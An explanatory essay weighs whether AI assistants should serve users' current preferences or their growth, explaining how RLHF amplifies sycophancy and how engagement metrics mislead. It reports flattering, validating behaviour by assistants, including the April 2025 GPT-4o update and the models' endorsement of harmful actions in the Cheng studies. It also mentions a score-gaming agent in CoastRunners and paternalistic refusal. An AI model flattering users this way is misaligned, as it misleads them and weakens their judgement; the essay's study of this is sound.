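# Should AI serve what people want now or what they could become?

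## The two aims and the kinds of preference

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so developers train the model further, usually by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they pick. To do this, developers must decide what a good answer is. In preference-centred AI, they aim at what users currently want, as shown by their requests, choices or ratings. In development-centred AI, they aim at users' growth in skill, judgement, character or self-direction, even where this differs from what users currently want.

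The two aims usually call for the same answer. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol should simply be told it. The aims call for different answers to requests such as those for praise, homework help or advice about a quarrel. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than a billion people now using stand-alone AI systems each month, so the choice of aim affects a great many people.

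One reason to serve people's current preferences is that they have lived in their own circumstances for years, while an assistant has only a few paragraphs of typed text to go on. Another is that their lives are their own, even when they choose badly. The economist John Harsanyi's "principle of preference autonomy" holds that a person's own wants are the standard for what is good for that person. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, de Vita rejects the moral theory built around this principle but grants that the principle remains immensely influential in welfare economics. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* applies the same idea to assistants. It says that an adviser who disagrees should say so openly and then help anyway, unless helping would cause harm, because the decision belongs to the user. Training an assistant around a picture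 of an improved user also raises a worry about power, because the company chooses that picture for millions of strangers.

But choices made in the moment can defeat what the same person cares about over years. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people choose things that harm them because they do not foresee the effect, because of addiction, or because they discount the future steeply. The problem exists even by the person's own standards, without imposing an outsider's ideal. The same person can want to write well and want the essay finished by midnight, and a system that counts only clicks will favour finishing by midnight. There is some evidence of this in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines Claude conversations and finds that those with more potential to disempower the user received higher approval ratings. Yoo (2026), in *Lovely,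 Not Loved*, contrasts "vacuum-cleaner AI", which clears away work and leaves the person no more capable, with "scaffolding AI", which brings something new within reach. His main example is a data scientist with no medical training who used ChatGPT and a protein-modelling program to help produce a cancer vaccine for his dog. This is a single anecdote, and it also supports serving what people want now, since the man grew by getting exactly the help he asked for.

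### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, described six of the possible aims between "do what I say" and "do what is good for me."

An assistant aligned with *instructions* does what the user tells it to do, but it can take them too literally. King Midas got what he asked for, and an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled collecting points and never finished the race. An assistant aligned with *intentions* does what the user meant, but even a well-understood intention can be misinformed or harmful. An assistant aligned with *revealed preferences* does what the user's behaviour suggests they prefer. This approach uses data the system actually has, but behaviour also reflects addiction, malice and adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options.

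The fourth target, *ideal preferences*, is what the user would want if rational and informed. No one can observe these preferences, so someone has to design a way to correct the user's actual ones. Gabriel adds, following David Hume, that a fully informed person may still want something self-destructive. Alignment with *interests* means doing what is objectively best for the user. Theories of well-being differ on what that includes, and an act such as stealing can serve someone's interests without being permissible. An assistant aligned with *values* does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel favours this target because principles can let the user direct the assistant within limits, but it leaves open which principles to use and who picks them.

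Following a person's instructions, intentions or revealed preferences is preference-centred. Serving their interests is closest to development-centred AI, but the two aren't the same, since sleep, company and a passing grade are all in a person's interests without necessarily making them more capable. Ideal preferences, which are those of an imagined, better-informed version of the person, can fit either aim, depending on how much that version differs from the real person.

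### Revealed, stated, reflective, ideal

A revealed preference is what an observer infers that a person wants from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual machine-learning version of the inference, known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is its expected utility, a number for how much the person values the likely result. The parameter β measures consistency. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. Researchers use the formula in reverse to infer what people value from their choices. If β is 1 and someone picks answer A over answer B 73% of the time, A must be worth about one unit more to them than B. The formula's weakness is that it treats mistakes as random, whereas human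 mistakes tend to be systematic. If a student puts off writing every week, the formula implies that they place little value on writing.

A stated preference is what a person says they want. It can be hard to interpret because people can mean different things by the same word. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) collected open-ended views and found that people define even truthfulness, on which they seem to agree, in conflicting ways.

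A reflective preference is one that a person endorses after thinking it over. It may not exist until they do that thinking. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds on research suggesting that people form their preferences in unfamiliar situations as they reflect.

An ideal preference is what a person would want if they were better informed and thinking more clearly, even if they never come to want it. Harsanyi, one of the classic defenders of preferences, emphasised preference autonomy but did not think that satisfying whatever people currently choose was enough. As Ng reports in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Harsanyi wanted moral judgements to rest on the preferences people would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it, and he excluded "spurious" preferences such as those arising from compulsion or self-deception.

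Students' use of AI for homework shows how serving what people want now can conflict with serving what they could become. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), published in March, reports results from the research institute RAND's survey panel of American students. The share using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025 (eSchool News, 2026). In a sample of 1,214, 67% said that more AI use for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up by more than ten points in ten months (MeriTalk, 2026). Students who use AI shared this concern, with 60% of them expressing it compared with 78% of those who do not use AI, according to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*.

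Many students therefore reveal a preference for using AI on homework while saying they worry about it. This need not be a contradiction, since a student may think the harm falls on other people or that the time saved is worth it. After thinking it over, a student might form a reflective preference for having AI explain the reading but not write the answers. The ideal preference depends on whether the habit actually damages thinking, which students cannot determine by introspection. Schwartz told Education Week (2026) that believing in the harm does not prove it, but that a handful of studies now suggest it is real.

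### A weak draft and a request for an essay

Suppose one such student has a draft that states a position and supports it with little more than repetition. She pastes it into an assistant and asks whether it is good. A minute later she asks the assistant to write the essay. Gabriel does not discuss this case, but his definitions imply fairly different replies.

| Target | She asks whether the draft is good | She asks for the essay |
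|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer as asked: no | Write it |
| Intentions | Work out whether she wants to improve the draft or only to know if it will pass, and answer that | Write it to fit the assignment, at her level |
| Revealed preferences | Give whatever students like her have rated highly; if that is praise, then praise | Write it, since students keep requesting and using such essays |
| Ideal preferences | Say that it is weak and why; she would want to know before the marker does | Probably help her revise, though this depends on why she is taking the course |
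| Interests | Say that it is weak, in a way that keeps her working | Coach her through a revision, unless something else matters more tonight |
| Values | Tell the truth | Decline if handing it in would be cheating; otherwise a matter of which values apply |

Revealed preferences clearly support praising the bad draft only if students do in fact reward praise. The student's intention could also support it, if she really only wants to hear something kind. The other kinds of preference don't clearly support it. A developer who cares only about doing what users ask and mean therefore has enough reason to give an honest verdict, without a theory of human growth.

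The essay is the harder request. If the course is compulsory and unrelated to anything she plans to do, she might still want the essay written for her even if she fully understood what she would learn by writing it herself. If she hopes to become a journalist, she probably would not. Her draft and the words she types are the same in both cases, so an assistant that sees only these cannot tell which student it is serving.

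### What alignment researchers have meant by "values"

Researchers who work on training assistants have mostly not written down which of these targets they chose. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four much-cited papers on training models with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. Two team members assessed each paper using thirteen questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% start from principles. The team also found that 87% use some form of utility maximisation, meaning that the system learns to make a single score as high as it can.

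All four starting papers train models on human comparisons, so a sample of their descendants was bound to feature preferences heavily. The readers also disagreed a fair amount. On whether a paper defines value, they gave the same answer 75% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The finding about preferences is more reliable, with 85.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.47. The finding that 53% of the papers treat values as static is unreliable, because the readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time.

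Leaving "values" undefined is also not always careless. One of the four starting papers is OpenAI's 2022 work on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. In it, OpenAI said explicitly that it had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its own labellers and researchers, and claimed nothing broader.

The review does support the claim that, in this influential line of work, preferences became the target largely by default, because the training method could use them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the resulting outlook "preferentist" and propose aligning assistants with the norms of a good assistant instead. Theorists had already begun to change their views by then. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, but notes that practitioners still rely on them heavily.

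### Three questions the debate merges

People arguing about the two aims often confuse three questions that need separate answers: what is good for a person, what an AI can know about it, and what an AI may do about it.

Whether it is good for the student to learn to write is a question about her life, not about software. One could answer it from her preferences, corrected as Harsanyi would correct them, or from a view of well-being that does not depend on her preferences. Ng, for example, argues that Harsanyi's own reasoning supports judging well-being by happiness rather than by informed preferences.

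There are severe technical limits on what an AI can know about a person's preferences. Gabriel notes that many different sets of goals fit the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that a person is trying to frustrate their own preferences. Asking people directly has limits too. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of each person's decisions in 13 new pairs when given their earlier choices, and 71% when given their written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choice data, which suggests that the participants had difficulty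 putting their preferences into words. When they picked which version of the AI should act for them, they did not choose the better one significantly more often than chance.

That supports learning from behaviour, but only narrowly. The experiment tested both methods against another set of choices, so it could not show whether either method tracks what people would endorse on reflection. Lotteries are also simple. Nobody's character is at stake in them, and the AI does not alter the gambler's tastes, whereas *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with AI partly constructs the preferences AI is supposed to serve.

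Whether an AI may override a request for the user's own good is a separate question. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational AI should act as a fiduciary, an adviser with a duty to put the client's best interests first. It considers the objection that such an adviser would refuse a user who asks for tips on the best vape, because vaping is unhealthy. It replies that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority, so a duty to care about someone's interests need not include a right to withhold things from them. Laukkonen and colleagues, who argue for AI that supports flourishing, think the answer depends on the user's consent. They accept that one user may authorise a system to hold them to their own longer-term goals, and that another may want one that simply follows instructions. They object to a developer defining those goals and enforcing them on the user's behalf.

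Someone can therefore believe that the student would be far better off writing the essay herself, and that the assistant has good reason to think so, but still believe the assistant should write it when she asks. Someone else can believe that her preferences determine what is good for her but still want the assistant to refuse, because the marker would grade her classmates against an essay she didn't write.

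## How training on approval produces flattery

An assistant that follows revealed preferences will praise the student's weak draft only if people reward praise. On the whole they do, by a modest margin. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can turn that slight preference into a strong habit of what researchers call sycophancy, which is agreeing with, praising or validating users more than the facts warrant.

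### From paired answers to a score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its assistants in stages. Once a model can predict text, OpenAI tunes it on examples of ideal answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. This last stage needs a rating for every answer the model writes, far more than people could supply, so developers have raters pick the better answer in each of a smaller set of pairs.

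A second model, the reward model, learns from these picks to give any answer a number, its reward. The usual link between the numbers and the picks is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and only the gap between them matters. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and β set to 1. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted percentages match the raters' picks as closely as possible. Solving for the gap gives

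r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters see the student's draft with two replies, one flattering and one honest, and 60% pick the flattering one. The flattering reply's reward advantage is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Some of those raters may have thought the draft was good, and others may have found the honest reply cold or felt sorry for her, but the reward model learns the same 0.41 advantage whatever their reasons.

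Developers then train the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the assistant can end up producing strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. The objective is to maximise

average reward − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

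new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/λ)

With two replies, training multiplies the odds of the flattering one by e^(0.41/λ). If λ is 0.1, that comes to about 58. A model that started with an even chance of flattering the student now does so about 98% of the time. The result depends heavily on both the raters' split and the weight of the penalty:

| Raters who prefer the flattering reply | Flattery after training, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
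|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

When the penalty λ is 1, the assistant flatters exactly as often as raters prefer flattery. With a lighter penalty, it flatters far more often than that. At λ = 0.1, users almost never see the honest reply, even though four in ten raters preferred it.

How often the model flatters before training also matters. The same training raises a 10% chance of flattery to 87%, but raises a 0.1% chance only to about 5%, so a model that almost never flatters at the start is fairly safe.

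The calculation is simplified to two replies, while a real model can write a vast number. It also assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model has learned their split perfectly, and that training reaches the exact optimum. The effect of a λ of 0.1 depends on the scale of the rewards. Developers also mix in other reward signals, so a 60 to 40 split among raters won't necessarily produce 98% flattery.

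### Do real raters lean towards agreement?

The 60% figure is invented, but the lean is real. The classic evidence is Sharma and colleagues' 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which found sycophancy in all five leading assistants it tested, across several kinds of writing task, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026). The paper also analysed a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had released for training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people would pick. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

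This made preference training a suspect without showing how it does the damage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply the missing steps. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied, and prove that at the optimum

change in the rate of sycophancy = Cov(sycophancy, e^(reward/λ)) / average of e^(reward/λ)

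The covariance (Cov) and the average are both taken over answers from the starting model. According to the formula, sycophancy rises when sycophantic answers are over-represented among those with the highest rewards. Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the rewards, and since the reward model learned from people's choices, we should look for the bias in those choices.

Training doesn't always increase sycophancy, even when agreeable replies win most comparisons. Suppose raters compare each of ten agreeable replies with the same honest reply. They prefer nine of the ten by 60 to 40, but the tenth endorses something dangerous and only 1% of raters pick it. The average reward of the agreeable replies is then slightly below that of the honest one, because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues show that when optimisation is very weak, this average determines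 whether sycophancy rises or falls, so here it would fall a little. When optimisation is strong, the highest rewards determine the result. If the ten agreeable replies start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, the dangerous one almost disappears, the other nine become more common, and the odds of getting an agreeable reply rise about fiftyfold. Training of this kind could keep the flattery raters like while removing what alarms them.

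Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models have this bias. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

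They also tested the prediction about direction with best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose where the rewards favoured agreement and fell where they favoured correction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it is limited to questions with an answer key and to open reward models, which may differ from those companies use in their products. On most of these prompts the rewards favoured the truth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that approval always pushes towards flattery.

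Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy increases as models become more capable. Shapira and colleagues cite studies from 2022 to 2025 in which larger models were more sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* compares 17 models. Alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger scale and training for reasoning made models more resistant. In both accounts, preference training increases sycophancy, which is the finding that bears on whether AI should serve what people want now or what they could become.

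### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented example of this process in a commercial product is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about 24 hours later.

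OpenAI published two accounts within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as one of the things OpenAI normally uses to train its models.

The second account, published on 2 May, gives these ratings a larger role. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

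A small shift in the balance between training signals can greatly change how often a model flatters, even if neither signal is badly wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose user approval favours a flattering reply by 0.41, as before, and a second signal for accuracy counts against it by 0.5. With λ at 0.1, a model that started at an even chance flatters 28% of the time. If the accuracy signal loses a third of its weight, the model flatters 67% of the time.

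Thumbs-up ratings may also be a worse kind of feedback than comparisons by hired raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because people favour replies that match their own beliefs. An independent rater only sometimes shares the user's misconceptions. The researchers haven't tested this, but it would apply to thumbs-up ratings, which come from the user who wrote the prompt. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

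OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before launch, when some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI launched it on that basis, a decision it later called wrong. User approval had helped train the model and was then used to test whether the training had worked, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

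The episode is weaker evidence about the cause than about the process. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and neither account reports a test that removed only the thumbs ratings. But OpenAI has the best view of its own training, and it had little to gain by blaming a signal it had chosen to add.

### What affirmation does to the person who gets it

Flattery would matter less if people discounted it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examines how often assistants side with users and how this affects those users. Its measure covers more than agreement with false statements. If a man says he thinks he did something wrong and the assistant tells him he did what was right for him, the assistant is flattering him even though it contradicts him.

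The team tested 11 models (four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven with openly available weights) on 11,587 prompts. For each model, they calculated how often its explicit verdicts on a user's action were favourable. They used a language model to classify the verdicts and checked its reliability.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. The paper's chart labels each bar with its difference from the human rate, so this appears to be a gap in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The team also took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and the community votes on who was in the wrong. The posters had all lost the vote, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging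 a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, covers the advice questions and the Reddit posts, according to Stanford (2026).

These rates leave out replies that gave no explicit verdict, which were common. The typical model's rate is based on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because the team selected posts that had lost the vote, and many individual commenters may have sided with the poster. The models, which include GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are no longer the newest. Even so, a model that sides with half of the people a crowd has judged to be wrong is a poor source of second opinions.

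Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit, in the role of someone the crowd had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an affirming or a disapproving assistant over eight rounds of live chat. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they felt they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows the effect of affirmation compared with disapproval.

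| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects are smallest in the live chat, which is the most realistic test, but one point on a seven-point scale is still a lot for a single conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones.

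Giving the replies a neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce their effect on people's judgement, and neither did telling people that the replies came from an AI. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The affirming replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be part of why they made people feel more in the right.

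People also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, reported 6 to 9% more trust in the assistant, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. These results matter for training on approval because ordinary ratings would have rewarded the reply that left people less willing to apologise. The rise in intended reuse also gives a company a commercial reason to leave the flattery in, although use of a product is a separate and less reliable guide to what people value.

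The experiments can't show lasting change, because participants answered right after one exchange and nobody checked whether they apologised in the following weeks. The participants were also American English speakers, and people elsewhere may expect more or less bluntness. There was no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore compare affirmation only with disapproval, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them more stubborn.

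Another weakness of the live chat is that no crowd had judged these conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. For them, greater confidence would not be a distortion, and an apology might be a mistake. The imagined disputes avoid this problem but require people to feel strongly about a quarrel they never had.

Longer studies have begun to appear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies, one of them three weeks long, with 3,075 participants. They found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. Most participants still chose the sycophantic assistant because it made them feel understood.

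In July, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter about the Cheng paper by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepts that the experiments show cause and effect, and calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preference. Meng mainly objects to the human baseline. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's point that people flatter one another too, so highly rated comments from strangers online may be a harsher standard than anyone meets in ordinary life. Meng warned that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

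Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right baseline depends on whether people expect an assistant to act as, for example, an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because users often treat AI as an objective outsider, and judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They conceded that friends and relatives might answer differently. An assistant may therefore flatter no more than a loyal friend does. But a person who asks a loyal friend usually knows the friend is on their side, while participants in the experiments often described the affirming assistant as "objective" or "fair".

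### Could better feedback fix it?

A defender of preference-centred AI can accept all this and still argue that the problem is how developers measure preferences. A thumbs-up records how someone feels a few seconds after reading a reply. If the student hands in her draft and gets a poor mark, she will probably think less of the assistant that praised it. Developers may have been asking users for their verdict too early.

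The formulas support this reply. If only 45% of raters prefer the flattering answer once they know how things turned out, training with λ at 0.1 cuts the chance of flattery from 50% to 12%. Training now amplifies a small preference for honesty, just as best-of-N reduced sycophancy wherever the reward models favoured correction.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can cure sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't show whether the chosen one is better or just more agreeable. This is a fair objection to collecting more of the same ratings, but a weaker one to changing what raters know when they choose. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a method proposed in 2025, raters see a simulated outcome of following the advice before they judge it, so developers don't have to wait weeks for the real one. After the rollback,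 OpenAI similarly promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Hindsight should work well where the user can see the result and trace it to the advice, as with a poor mark or a laptop that lacks the feature a salesman promised. Advice about quarrels is harder to judge this way. Suppose a man falls out with his sister, and an assistant tells him he was right. He doesn't apologise and they stop speaking. A month later he may conclude that his sister is even more unreasonable than he thought, and give the assistant the top rating, because he never sees what an apology would have brought. If the conviction that Cheng and colleagues measured lasts that long, the flattery will also still be affecting his judgement when he rates the advice.

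A simulation could show him both futures, but it would have to include the sister's reaction, and someone would have to decide how forgiving she is. The feedback would then depend partly on how the simulation portrays his family and less on his own experience of them.

Asking users which reply was more objective, instead of which one they liked, doesn't obviously help either. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A question about objectivity could therefore also reward flattery.

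Another option is to leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the example of the two replies, this means subtracting 0.41 from the flattering reply's reward, which restores the even chance. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so training needs a reliable way to detect agreement and some way to tell when the user is wrong. That is simple for questions about capital cities, but for a family quarrel it requires judging who behaved badly, which is what the user was asking. The method only prevents an increase, so it doesn't reduce any sycophancy the model had before training.

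Developers also can't simply train for disagreement. Cheng told the Mountain View Voice (*That's a great point*, 2026) that a model could avoid sycophancy by declining every question about relationships. The difficult part, she said, is reducing flattery while keeping the assistant useful.

Much of the flattery described here looks like a failure to measure preferences well, and better-timed feedback and a separate signal for accuracy could correct much of it. But some people want the flattery itself. A woman whose partner has just left her may want to spend an evening hearing that she did nothing wrong, know that this is flattery, and still be glad of it a year later, in which case ratings given in hindsight would favour that answer too.

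## Why heavy use is a poor guide to what people value

Users at least give an opinion when they rate something, but companies have far more data on engagement, such as how long people stay, how many messages they send and whether they come back the next day. This data is a poor guide to what people value. The argument for relying on it is that people have other things to do with an evening, so if they keep choosing a product, it is presumably good for them, or at least better than the alternatives.

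Heavy use is often a sign that people value a product. Someone who has opened the same translation app on every trip for five years almost certainly finds it useful. She decides to open it each time, she can tell whether the waiter understood her, and nothing keeps her in the app once she has the phrase. Use becomes weaker evidence as these conditions fail. When the next video starts automatically, the viewer doesn't have to decide to watch it, and a man who talks to a chatbot every night may not know how he would feel if he had spent those nights differently.

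### A user with two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the crisps, so the host refills the bowl, but she was hoping he would take it away. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in their model tries to make its users as well off as possible, but it can measure only how long they stay.

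Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's view counts as what she really values. She goes through a stream of posts or videos. If an item hooks her impulsive side, she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing how she tends to behave once she is there. Four numbers describe her situation:

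- v is the average value she gets from an item while she still wants to be there.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her reflective side wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

While her reflective side is interested, she gets through 1 + q + q² + … items on average, which adds up to 1/(1 − q), and each leaves her better off by v − W. Once she has had enough, she carries on for as long as items keep hooking her. That adds p + p² + p³ + … items, or p/(1 − p), and each costs her W because she gets nothing from it. So

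average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p can increase engagement because it lengthens the session, but it also lowers the session's value to her. If that value falls below zero, her reflective side stops opening the app.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so that she wants ten items per visit and gains half a unit from each.

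| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items per session | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

If a company kept making her feed more tempting, her sessions would grow by half, and then she would stop using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. Better content can produce sessions of the same length. If p is 0 and q rises to 14/15, she also stays for 15 items, and they are worth 7.5 to her.

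Some temptation can be good for her, because the items that hook people may also be better. Suppose v is 1.5 + 0.4p. Her value now peaks at 6, when p is 1/2, so a feed with no temptation would leave her worse off. The longest sessions, of almost 19 items, still come when p is about 0.9 and she gains nothing.

Engagement can also mislead even when people aren't acting on impulse. If q is 0.95 and v is only 1.2, she willingly stays for 20 items but gains 4 units, less than she gained from ten better items. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Similarly, an assistant could improve its engagement figures by spreading a simple answer over six exchanges. Kleinberg and colleagues show that session length is a fairly safe target when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

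The model depends on treating a user's reflective side as the real person, which someone who idled away an evening and enjoyed it might dispute. It also assumes that users predict their own behaviour correctly, so in the model they never keep using an app that leaves them worse off on average.

### Evidence from social media

Real users seem to know themselves less well than that. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that tested two interventions with roughly 2,000 American adults. One paid people to cut down on social media for a limited time. Their use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of it had been habit. The other let people set limits on their own future screen time, and this reduced their use substantially. People who were content with how they would behave next week would have had little reason to restrict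 themselves.

People also paid little attention to how their habits formed and were only partly aware of their problems with self-control. This removes some of the protection users have in Kleinberg's model, because a person who underestimates how long she will stay on an app can keep opening it when it isn't worth it to her. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate.

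The 31% figure is based on comparing actual use with use under perfect self-control, which nobody has observed, and the data come from a year when many people were stuck at home. Even at 31%, self-control problems leave more than two-thirds of use unexplained. On these figures, time spent is a biased measure of what people want, but it still gives a company some information.

An experiment on total use can't reveal whether a platform shows people the wrong things. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts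 that user followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards, by 0.17 SD. Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these. People preferred the chronological political tweets to the algorithm's, by 0.18 SD, but slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 SD.

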